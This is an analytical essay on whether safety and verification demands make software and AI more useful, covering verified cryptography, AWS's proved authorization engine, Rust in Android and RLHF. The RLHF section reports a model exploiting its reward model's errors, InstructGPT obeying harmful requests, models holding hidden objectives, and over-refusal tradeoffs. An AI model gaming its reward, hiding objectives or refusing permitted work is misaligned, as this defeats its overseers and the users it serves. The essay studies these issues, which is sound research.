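1. The user chooses a prime and a way to split the numbers, such as five limbs of 51 bits.
2. The system carries out in advance every step that depends only on those choices. Loops and lists disappear, leaving a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications.
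3. It calculates the largest value each variable can hold. If two inputs can each reach $2^{31}$, their sum can reach $2^{32}$, which is just too big for a 32-bit variable, so the system uses 64 bits.
4. It prints the result as C code.

The proofs cover the arithmetic and the variable sizes but not the printing or the C compiler. When the team first ran its code for P-256, then the most widely used curve, the answers were wrong because GCC had compiled the code incorrectly.

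Erbsen and colleagues timed the main Curve25519 operation on an Intel processor:

| Implementation | Processor cycles |
|---|---|
| amd64-64, handwritten assembly | 151,586 |
| Fiat, 64-bit, with an extra optimisation | 152,195 |
| sandy2x, handwritten assembly | 154,313 |
| HACL*, another verified library | 154,982 |
| donna, handwritten 64-bit C | 168,502 |
| Fiat, 64-bit, standard | 174,637 |
| Fiat, 32-bit | 310,585 |
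| donna, handwritten 32-bit C | 529,812 |

They thought that a small change in the processor or compiler might reorder the five fastest. Other researchers had also verified the arithmetic in amd64-64, so the comparison is not purely between verified and unverified code. On P-256, the generated code needed at least 1,143 cycles for one basic operation, about the same as the 1,151 for handwritten C from the encryption library OpenSSL. Handwritten assembly took only about 550 to 650 cycles.

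Google adopted Fiat's generated code for Curve25519 and P-256 in BoringSSL, the encryption library in Chrome and Android. BoringSSL's developers had an idea for speeding up part of Curve25519 with precomputed tables, but had not thought it worth rewriting and reviewing the old assembly code. They used Fiat to generate a new C version without consulting Fiat's developers, and it ran more than twice as fast as the old one. The tables may explain most of the speedup, but the generator made the change easy enough to attempt. BoringSSL's developers also generated a 32-bit version of P-256, which they had never bothered to write by hand. They kept the handwritten P-256 assembly for servers that needed the speed and could install fixes quickly.

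In 2019 Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of browsers' secure web connections used code from Fiat Cryptography, their project. Later slides, *Fiat Cryptography A Formally Verified Compiler for Finite Field Arithmetic*, put the figure at "probably over 95%". BoringSSL's developers wanted secure code anyway, but Fiat also let them write fast code with less effort. That makes it a better candidate for a general advance than CompCert or seL4.

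### Random search with a proved checker

Amazon's s2n-bignum library gets its speed from assembly code that experts wrote, which is then verified. *CryptOpt* (2023), by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, instead uses a program to search for fast assembly code. The program starts from an arbitrary but correct sequence of instructions for one of Fiat's functions. It makes a small random change, such as moving an operation earlier, times both versions on the actual processor, and keeps the new one if it is no slower. It tries 1,000 changes on each of 20 starting points, then another 180,000 on the best one.

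The search is unproved, so a separate checker runs the final instructions on symbols instead of numbers and compares the result with the Fiat original. If one version calculates $(x + y) + z$ and the other $y + (z + x)$, the checker reduces both to the same form. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that programs with matching forms always give the same results. The check takes about 0.3 seconds for Curve25519 multiplication and about five minutes for the largest function they tried. CompCert's register allocation also combines an unproved search with a proved checker.

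Across ten processors, CryptOpt's verified code was on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's version of the same functions and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's, but ordinary compilers are poor at this kind of arithmetic. Expert assembly was harder to beat. When Kuepper and colleagues put CryptOpt's code into two versions of OpenSSL's Curve25519, one became about 1 percent faster and the other about 1 percent slower.

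The proof made the result safe to use without an expert reading hundreds of instructions. It did not create the speed, since an unverified search could have found the same fast instructions. Skipping such a check is risky, however. In most of Kuepper and colleagues' trials, STOKE, an older search tool, either ran out of time or produced faulty code.

### AI and the cost of proof

Few organisations can spend 25 person-years on a kernel, and CompCert lacks some standard optimisations partly because each one needs a proof. AI is reducing the work this takes. In September 2025 researchers released a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for "vericoding", in which a language model writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44 percent in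 Verus, a similar system for Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. On tasks that required only the proof of a Dafny program, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

Models have improved greatly since then. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 67 times as long as the seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, as the much shorter second version of the Riemann proof shows, and a kernel proof also has to deal with pointers, hardware and code that keeps changing. But a system that can produce millions of lines of valid proof in days could probably do much of the work that took the seL4 team years.

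People would still have to decide what to prove. The vericoding benchmark comes with specifications, but a company verifying its own product has to write them. AI should therefore cut costs most where a good specification already exists. CompCert, for example, could add the loop optimisations that GCC has had for decades without changing its correctness theorem. If AI can cheaply write the proofs for those optimisations, the code CompCert produces should run at closer to the speed of GCC's.

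## Records from deployed software at Amazon and Google

The timings of CompCert and Fiat Cryptography come mostly from tests on selected programs. Amazon and Google have published records from software in daily use. These records cover far more users and show how strict demands affect the people who release and maintain the code. But neither company was running an experiment, so the records seldom include a fair comparison.

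Amazon makes the broader claim, that verified code at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, has often run faster than the unverified code it replaced. Byron Cook, who founded AWS's Automated Reasoning Group, reports this in *An unexpected discovery*. He explains that bug fixes made during verification often speed the code up, and that proofs give engineers the confidence to try further optimisations.

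### Amazon's authorization engine

AWS checks every request, such as one to read a stored file, against rules the customer has written. One rule might let an employee read everything in a folder, while another denies access to a single file in it. The authorization engine allows a request only if at least one rule allows it and none denies it. The engine makes about a billion decisions a second, and a wrong one could expose private data or lock a customer out.

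Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* how AWS replaced its authorization engine. The old engine had been in use for about a decade, and its maintainers found it increasingly hard to convince themselves that a complex change was safe. In 2019 they decided they needed more assurance. The demand for proof therefore came before the gain in speed, although they wanted proof partly to make optimisations easier to release.

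The project took four years:

1. Engineers wrote a specification of the old engine's behaviour that was simple enough to read but that a computer could also run. They tested an early version against the old engine and corrected 13 differences.
2. They wrote a fast engine in Dafny and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification. For example, a rule can use a star to stand for any text, as in "photo-\*.jpg". The specification tries every way of matching the star, which can take exponentially long. The fast version's running time grows only with the square of the length.
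3. They translated the Dafny code into Java, using a compiler that they wrote themselves because Dafny's own compiler tended to produce slow and unreadable Java.
4. They ran the new engine on live requests alongside the old one, which continued to make the real decisions.

The live comparison exposed seven more differences, all caused by mistakes in the specification. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, assuming that nobody would need them. The old engine used milliseconds and occasionally reached a different decision because of them. No proof could have caught this, because the new code matched its specification. The final version agreed with the old engine on $10^{15}$ decisions, about as many as AWS makes in eleven and a half days. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 without incident.

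The new engine cut the average time per decision by 65 percent. A decision that used to take 100 units of time now takes 35, so the speedup is

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.65} \approx 2.9$$

which Chakarov and colleagues round to threefold. Cook's post, apparently from the same year, describes the engine as "50% faster than its predecessor". If he means that each decision takes half as long, the speedup is twofold. If he means that the engine makes 50 percent more decisions in the same time, it is only 1.5-fold. He may have used an earlier measurement, but he does not explain the figure. Chakarov and colleagues support theirs with a week of data from before and after the switch for each of four busy services, where the average time fell by 69 percent. They do not disclose the actual times.

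It is unclear how much of the gain came from the proofs. Chakarov and colleagues write that the initial rewrite was already faster than the old engine and that they optimised it further after seeing how it handled live requests, but they do not say how much each stage contributed. Some of the rewrite's advantage probably did not come from verification. The old engine matched wildcards with a general-purpose library, while the new one uses a routine written for the job, which any team could have added in ordinary Java.

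One of the later optimisations depended more directly on proof. Programs often copy data in case another part of the program changes the original. The team used logical conditions about memory to identify data that nothing would change, and removed the code that copied it. They proved each optimisation correct before trying it on live requests, and none caused a wrong decision.

AWS might have accepted an unverified rewrite after the same live comparison, since agreement on $10^{15}$ decisions is strong evidence by itself. But it would have had to repeat much of that testing after every later change. The proofs probably helped more with keeping the engine fast and correct than with making it fast.

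The proofs also took a lot of work to maintain. The engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. At one point, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to that proof, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team reduced the number of fragile proof obligations from 41 to 4, partly by writing out steps it had previously left to the automatic prover.

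Cook reports a different kind of benefit at S3, Amazon's storage service. Engineers could not find the cause of a bug in the index that S3 uses to locate stored data. They wrote a formal specification, found the bug, and proved there were no others of the same type. They then went from updating the index about once every three months to updating it every one to two months. Customers received improvements sooner, though the code itself did not necessarily run faster.

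### RSA signatures

A website can prove its identity to a browser by signing a message with RSA, a widely used encryption method. Signing requires many multiplications of numbers at least 2,048 bits long. *Formal verification makes RSA faster*, a post from Amazon Science, explains how engineers sped up signing on Graviton2, a processor that Amazon designed for its own data centres.

Graviton2 can do about ten additions in the time it takes to do one multiplication, so the engineers used Karatsuba's algorithm, a method from the early 1960s that replaces some multiplications with additions. To multiply 23 by 41 in the usual way takes four small multiplications: 2×4, 2×1, 3×4 and 3×1. Karatsuba's algorithm needs three:

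$$2 \times 4 = 8, \qquad 3 \times 1 = 3, \qquad (2+3)(4+1) = 25$$

Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, which is the number of tens the two missing products contribute. The answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. The saving grows when a program splits very large numbers repeatedly.

The engineers then moved some of the remaining multiplications to the processor's vector unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once and can work in parallel with the ordinary multiplier. They also rewrote a table lookup to use vector instructions. Each row of this table gives the total gain in signatures per second over the original code:

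| Version | 2,048- and 4,096-bit keys | 3,072-bit keys |
|---|---|---|
| Karatsuba's algorithm | 31–49% | not used |
| With vector instructions and the new table lookup (released) | 81–94% | 33% |
| With automatic scheduling and some precalculated numbers (held back) | 95–120% | 46% |

With 2,048-bit keys, the released version raised the rate from 299 to 541 signatures per second.

The engineers could have used these techniques without a proof, but their proof in HOL Light made it acceptable to release code this intricate. Cook says that before AWS used such proofs, an optimisation to its encryption code often needed months of review. The new code is in AWS-LC, an encryption library that anyone can use for free, so people who never asked for a proof benefit too. But the engineers tuned the code for one processor, and other processors may gain less.

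Proofs of encryption code seem to need less upkeep than proofs of the authorization engine. In the slides *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, Peng (2024) counts about 16 proof fixes for 616 proposed changes to AWS-LC in 2023. However, the proofs covered only some of the library's algorithms, so many of those changes probably did not involve verified code.

### A faster version that had to wait

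The version in the last row of the table used SLOTHY, a program that rearranges instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. SLOTHY searches for the fastest order that satisfies a set of constraints, such as keeping each instruction after the ones whose results it uses. Amazon's engineers found the result hard to verify, so they did not add it to AWS-LC, although for 3,072-bit keys it would have been about 9 percent faster than the version they released.

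The engineers have since found ways around the difficulty. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) prove that a fast routine always gives the same result as a simpler, already verified one, so the simpler routine's proof of correctness also applies to the fast one. Like CryptOpt's checker, their software works on symbols instead of numbers. When instructions have been reordered, it records what each instruction in the simpler routine produces, then proves that its counterpart in the fast one produces the same thing.

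Mazzucato and colleagues used this method on a SLOTHY-scheduled version of Montgomery reduction, a step in RSA and probably the code that had been held back. They do not say whether AWS-LC now uses it for RSA. According to SLOTHY's documentation, AWS-LC does include other verified, SLOTHY-optimised code, for key agreement on Curve25519, based on a design by the programmer Emil Lenngren. Peng's slides show that the main Curve25519 operation nearly doubled in speed, from 6,497 to 12,868 operations per second.

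The delay therefore led to a better verification method, which made more optimisations possible. For ML-KEM, a new encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, Amazon wrote proofs that do not depend on the order of the instructions, so engineers can run SLOTHY again for a new processor without changing the proof.

### How often is verified code faster?

On Graviton processors, Amazon's verified ML-KEM code performs 2.08 to 2.78 times as many operations per second as the code it replaced, according to *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* by Kostic, Becker and colleagues. But the old code was the standard's reference implementation, which is written in plain C and valued for its clarity. Researchers had already published faster methods, so anyone willing to write and check the assembly code could have achieved a large speedup.

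AES-XTS, which AWS uses to encrypt stored data, had much less room for improvement. Experts had already optimised the existing assembly code, which processed five blocks at a time. Engineers simplified the code's structure, used SLOTHY on the encryption half and wrote the largest proof so far in the s2n-bignum library. Amazon's *Formally verified AES-XTS* reports that for typical inputs of 512 bytes, the new version was about as fast as the old one or slightly faster.

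The gains were largest where the old code was simple or out of date, and smallest where somebody had already worked hard to make it fast. This is what one would expect if proofs mainly help a company make improvements it has put off.

Cook's word "often" is harder to assess because his three examples come from ten years of work at a company that sells security and decides which projects to write about. Amazon has published some less flattering results, including the small gain for AES-XTS and the delayed RSA code, but these appear in accounts of projects that succeeded.

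### Rust in Android

Google's evidence is about a type system rather than individual proofs. Android, its phone operating system, is written largely in C and C++, which let programmers control memory directly but do not guarantee memory safety. Rust offers similar control and adds rules that prevent most memory errors. Its compiler allows either several parts of a program to read a piece of data or one part to change it, but not both at once.

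If a program saves the memory address of an item in a list and then adds more items, the list may outgrow its space and move. The saved address then points to memory that may hold something else. A C++ compiler will usually accept this program, but a Rust compiler rejects it because Rust does not let a program add to a list while another part of the program is still using an item in it. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do some things the compiler cannot check.

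Google adopted Rust for security, and in 2025 memory errors fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, describes the effect on developers' speed as a bigger surprise. In comparisons of Rust changes with C++ changes of similar size, he reports that:

- Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions before reviewers accepted them.
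- They spent about 25 percent less time in review.
- Developers had to reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often after adding them to Android.

Vander Stoep tried to make the comparison fair by grouping changes by size and counting only those by Android platform developers, many of whom write both Rust and C++. A line of Rust does slightly more than a line of C++, which if anything biases the comparison in favour of C++. He also found that the differences persisted as more of the team took up Rust, though he suspects that growing experience with Rust explains a large improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024.

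These controls leave out some important differences, because changes of the same size can vary widely in difficulty. A 100-line change to an old C++ service can break many programs that depend on it, while a 100-line change to a new Rust component may affect hardly anything else. Vander Stoep concentrated on new and actively developed code, but actively developed code can include fifteen-year-old components. If Google tends to use Rust for new, self-contained components, developers would need to reverse fewer Rust changes even if the language made no difference.

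The developers may also differ. Those who learned Rust early might be unusually careful or unusually interested in their work, and this problem remains even if some developers write both languages. Comparing each developer's Rust changes with their own C++ changes, ideally in components of the same age, would be more informative.

The figures also leave out the time it takes to write a change. Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes that a C++ reviewer would have to find, so some of the work may happen before anyone starts counting revisions. Vander Stoep gives no absolute rates. A fourfold drop in reversals would save a great deal of work if developers reversed 8 percent of large C++ changes, but very little if they reversed 0.4 percent.

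The evidence on security is stronger, although it rests on a single case. In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Google has found one potential memory vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its historical C and C++ code.

An estimate from one event is very uncertain. If such errors occur independently, a 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, or from 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even the upper limit is roughly 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. Some of the gap may arise because researchers have had longer to find errors in the older code, or because Google used Rust for different kinds of component. But even if nine out of ten Rust vulnerabilities were still undiscovered, the density would be only 2 per million lines. Differences in the code could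 easily explain a 25 percent saving in review time, but probably not a gap this large.

The drop in memory errors shows only that Rust met Google's demand for memory safety, but many people with no particular interest in security also use the language. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, wrote its widely used library for splitting text into tokens in Rust for speed.

### Research on typed languages

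Independent researchers have spent years trying to measure whether type systems improve software. Most compare static typing, in which a compiler checks types before a program runs, with dynamic typing, in which type errors appear only while it runs. Rust and C++ are both statically typed, so this research can't confirm or refute Google's figures, but it does show how easily a comparison of languages can go wrong.

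In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub*, Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) examined 729 projects in 17 languages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted bug-fixing changes, adjusting for each project's age, size, activity and number of developers. Static typing was associated with slightly fewer bugs. They called the effects modest and warned that other differences between projects might explain them.

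Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data from the study by Ray's team and found serious problems. The original study identified bug fixes by searching for words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' descriptions of their changes. Programmers who read a sample of these changes judged that about a third of those labelled as bug fixes were something else. Many files counted as TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, were translations of menus and messages that used the same file extension. After corrections, only four languages had a statistically significant association with bugs, and the effects were very small. Ray's team published a rebuttal, but neither side thinks the effects are large.

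Google's records avoid one of these problems, since a reversed change is easier to identify than a bug fix. But they share a more basic problem with the GitHub studies, because nobody assigned the languages at random. Google also chose to publish its own results, whereas the hundreds of projects in the GitHub studies had no say in what the researchers published.

In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) examined individual bugs instead of comparing different projects. They took 400 bugs that developers had already fixed in JavaScript, a dynamically typed language, added type annotations to the faulty code by hand, and ran two type checkers, TypeScript and Flow. Each would have detected 15 percent of the bugs. This figure probably understates the benefit of types, because the sample contains only bugs that had survived the developer's own testing. It also leaves out the work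 of writing and maintaining the annotations.

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of a programming language from those of the people who choose it. In 2010, Stefan Hanenberg asked 49 people to write a parser, a program that works out the structure of a text, in a language he had designed. Some used a version with static types, and the others used a version without them. After 27 hours of work, he found that static types neither shortened nor lengthened development time.

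A later experiment by Hanenberg and colleagues, *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (2014), gave 33 people code they had not written. Static types helped them use undocumented code and fix type errors, but did not help with errors in a program's logic. The two experiments probably disagree because their tasks differed. People reading unfamiliar code can learn from the types what each value is for, which someone writing a small program alone already knows.

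Reviewing a change to Android is much more like the second situation. Reviewers can already see the type of each value in C++, but in Rust they can also see which parts of a program may change it, and Rust guarantees that safe code won't use it after it no longer exists. Reviewers can then spend less time looking for memory errors, which plausibly shortens reviews, but measuring the difference would require an experiment that gives reviewers the same change in both languages.

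## Learning from human feedback: usefulness gained, safety cost and disputed credit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best-known case of safety research that made AI more useful. AI developers have tested its effect many times by training a copy of a model on human feedback and comparing it with the original. Google can't do the equivalent for Android, which would mean rewriting ten years of code in another language. The gain in usefulness is hard to dispute, but it is less clear whether the part of the training that prevents harm contributed to it, or whether other people would soon have developed the method for commercial reasons.

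### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.
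3. The team trained a reward model to predict these comparisons.
4. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable.

The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

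If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose $A$ 73 percent of the time. Chess ratings are similar, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the loss, $-\log P$, for the choices people made. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose $A$ and 1.31 if the person chose $B$, so the surprising choice changes the scores more.

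In the last step, the language model learns to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the model in training. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model in training is 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer, the penalty for that answer is about 0.7 points.

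The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this at Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one to train a language model. At first, the language model's answers scored increasingly well on both reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training gave noticeably higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit that reward model's errors. They used such a small penalty in their own training that they thought it might be unnecessary, so developers must also watch for this exploitation in other ways.

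### The safety motive

The safety motive for RLHF is on record from the start, unlike Milner's reasons for adding types to ML. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A simple formula may reward behaviour nobody wants, a problem the paper connected with recent concerns about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) announced the work as a step towards safe AI. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) presented it as part of DeepMind's research on technical AI safety.

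The 2017 paper also gave an ordinary engineering motive. Reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on tasks with a clear score, such as games, and a way to train systems without one would make it useful for many more tasks.

In the experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip that showed better behaviour. This took them between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The agents learned most of the tasks without access to the real score, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. On some tasks the human feedback worked better than the real score, perhaps because people gave credit for partial progress.

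Paul Christiano gave a fuller account of his reasons in 2023. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it on people's evaluations of its actions. He expected this to run into serious trouble once people could no longer judge the consequences of those actions, and he wanted researchers to work on that problem. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on at all, so he set out to show that they weren't. His account agrees with the 2017 documents, though he wrote it six years later and may have simplified the events.

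Safety researchers didn't invent learning from preferences. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, and listed more than a dozen other studies of learning from human ratings or rankings. They described their main contribution as making the approach work with deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour.

### What the first models gained and lost

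The contractors who judged InstructGPT preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. This fell to 71 percent when the team gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples, so part of the original gap was due to GPT-3 having no indication of what kind of answer people wanted. InstructGPT was also more accurate on tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text. Its answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

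The reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computing that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, this kind of training was a better investment than a larger model.

Training on human feedback also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension, choosing a sensible ending to a passage, and translating French into English. The team called this an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 at choosing endings but still trailed it on translation and two tests of reading comprehension. Increasing the penalty for drift worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and didn't fully restore the reading scores.

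Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to be both helpful and harmless. The small models got worse on tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion, which Bai and colleagues call a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without examples and did about as well as before when given examples. The feedback may explain some of the difference, because almost all of it was about answers written by 52-billion-parameter models and may have suited small models badly.

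OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions. The average score rose from 73.7 to 74.0 percent, which is practically no change, but scores on individual exams moved in both directions:

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
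| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Many of these changes could be due to chance. The largest gain in the table, in chemistry, is probably a difference of seven questions, since the scores match 31 and 38 correct answers out of 60.

Training on human feedback made GPT-4 less well calibrated. Before this training, answers to which the model gave an 80 percent probability were right about 80 percent of the time. Afterwards, its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. This makes it harder to know when to trust the model, and an average exam score doesn't reveal the problem.

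### New ability or easier access

People liked the models trained with RLHF much more, yet the training didn't increase GPT-4's knowledge of chemistry or law on average. RLHF probably mostly made existing abilities easier to use. For example, Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, and it replied with four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT gave an explanation, though not quite a correct one. GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time, so it had some of the ability but used it unreliably.

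Researchers test for this by giving a model several attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@32 is the share it solves at least once in 32. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10 percent, but its pass@32 is about 97 percent. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50 percent and pass@32 falls to 50 percent, so the model is more reliable but can solve fewer problems.

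*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics. When reinforcement learning followed the usual training on examples, pass@1 kept rising while pass@32 fell. Other orders of training gave different results. The experiment did not directly test RLHF, in which the reward comes from human preferences.

Bai and colleagues ran a closer test by applying RLHF to models that already specialised in Python, using feedback that contained hardly any code. The largest model then did better on programming problems, whether it had one attempt or 100, which suggests that RLHF did more than narrow its existing answers. But the gain was modest, and the same model without RLHF did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of examples, so it probably had the ability already.

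The distinction often doesn't matter to users. Most people get little use from an ability that only a skilled prompt writer can bring out, and RLHF made such abilities available to everyone. It matters more for the causal claim. If RLHF mainly makes existing abilities accessible, better prompts and training on good examples can produce some of the same gains, and the advance depends less on RLHF.

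### The safety part on its own

InstructGPT, the most famous success of RLHF, had almost no training in avoiding harm. During training, OpenAI's contractors prioritized helpfulness even when a user asked for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually obeyed such requests. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

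Whether InstructGPT counts as a benefit of safety work therefore depends on which safety demand is meant. Christiano and colleagues wanted AI systems that pursue what people actually want, and InstructGPT is clearly progress towards that. It is much weaker evidence that teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it better at anything else.

Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness and found that it conflicted with helpfulness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful answer, and the reverse was also true. Some early language models responded to any sign of unhappiness by recommending therapy. Refusing is easy to learn, because a model only has to recognise a harmful request and decline it. The data taught little else, because contractors had picked the more harmful of two answers, which showed the model what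 to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply looks like.

Larger models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When the team gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training the reward model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in the smallest model but only 1.5 percent in the largest. Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises capabilities, and for large models they answered with "an almost-categorical no." However, their main benchmark results compare the original model with one trained for both goals. The improvement could have come entirely from the helpfulness training, and the harmlessness training could have had no effect or even reduced it.

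Later studies come closer to isolating the effect of safety training because they start with a capable model and then add safety training. Several use reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* adds that, of the two safety datasets in that experiment, the one that produced the safer model also reduced its general abilities more.

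Researchers have since tried many ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training, and cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning do less harm. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. It aims to improve safety "without compromising the general capability". Researchers evidently regard avoiding any loss as success. According to the survey, a slight loss remained even with earlier remedies.

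Some safety training does not measurably reduce a model's capabilities. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training GPT-4.1 to admit to hidden objectives when asked. The model's scores on difficult tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge did not change significantly. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so it could easily miss a small change, but the general-knowledge test used 1,000 questions. Training in honesty is less likely to make a model withhold useful answers than training in refusal.

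In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a much larger study from Anthropic. AI agents invented 1,601 training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and obeying prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They tested the methods on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

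Chen and colleagues required methods to preserve capability, but their check was lenient. They tested knowledge, mathematics and following precise instructions with 200 or 300 questions each, so few that a score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before a method failed. They acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

Knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten methods they report, and mathematics scores did so for seven. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these falls is statistically significant individually, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The actual chance is higher because the ten cases share five starting models and one set of questions, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation.

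That loss matters because RLHF improved instruction following more than anything else in InstructGPT, and safety training seems to have reversed some of that gain. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the agents worked with small models and half an hour of training, and had no incentive to preserve more capability once a method passed the check. In a separate test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI agent brought the model's safety score close to that of the released version with only about 2,400 training examples, so the effort needed to develop safety training may be falling quickly.

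### The negative-tax argument and its critics

*The case for a negative alignment tax* uses RLHF as its first example of a safety technique that improves performance. The essay says RLHF probably won't work for much more powerful systems, and doesn't treat it as a solution to alignment. Its argument is mainly strategic, that because companies will build more capable AI in any case, researchers should look for more techniques that improve safety and capability together, and not treat every gain in capability as a failure.

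The essay says GPT-4 is much more useful and much better aligned than its base version, "the opposite of what the 'alignment tax' model would have predicted". GPT-4 is more useful in the sense that most people would choose it over the base model. But its exam scores barely changed after the training, so whether it shows a negative alignment tax depends on whether one measures usefulness or knowledge.

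One commenter objected that the two halves of the comparison overlap, because a model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, and fixing this improves both scores. He suggested that there would be a real tax if, for instance, the base model occasionally wrote brilliant code with a hidden flaw and the trained model reliably wrote mediocre code without one.

Another commenter separated helpfulness from harmlessness. He thought capabilities would probably improve if developers asked people to reward only helpful answers and ignore harm. Users already complain about refusals. In reply, the essay's side conceded that it may be too simple to say a whole technique has a negative tax when a small change in how developers apply it could produce a badly behaved model. The later tests fit the commenter's view quite well, since safety training led to losses or no clear change, and no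 general improvement.

A third objection was that safety work that improves a model still has an opportunity cost if the company could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. The principle is sound, but InstructGPT is a poor example of it, because few other uses of so little computing could have improved the model as much.

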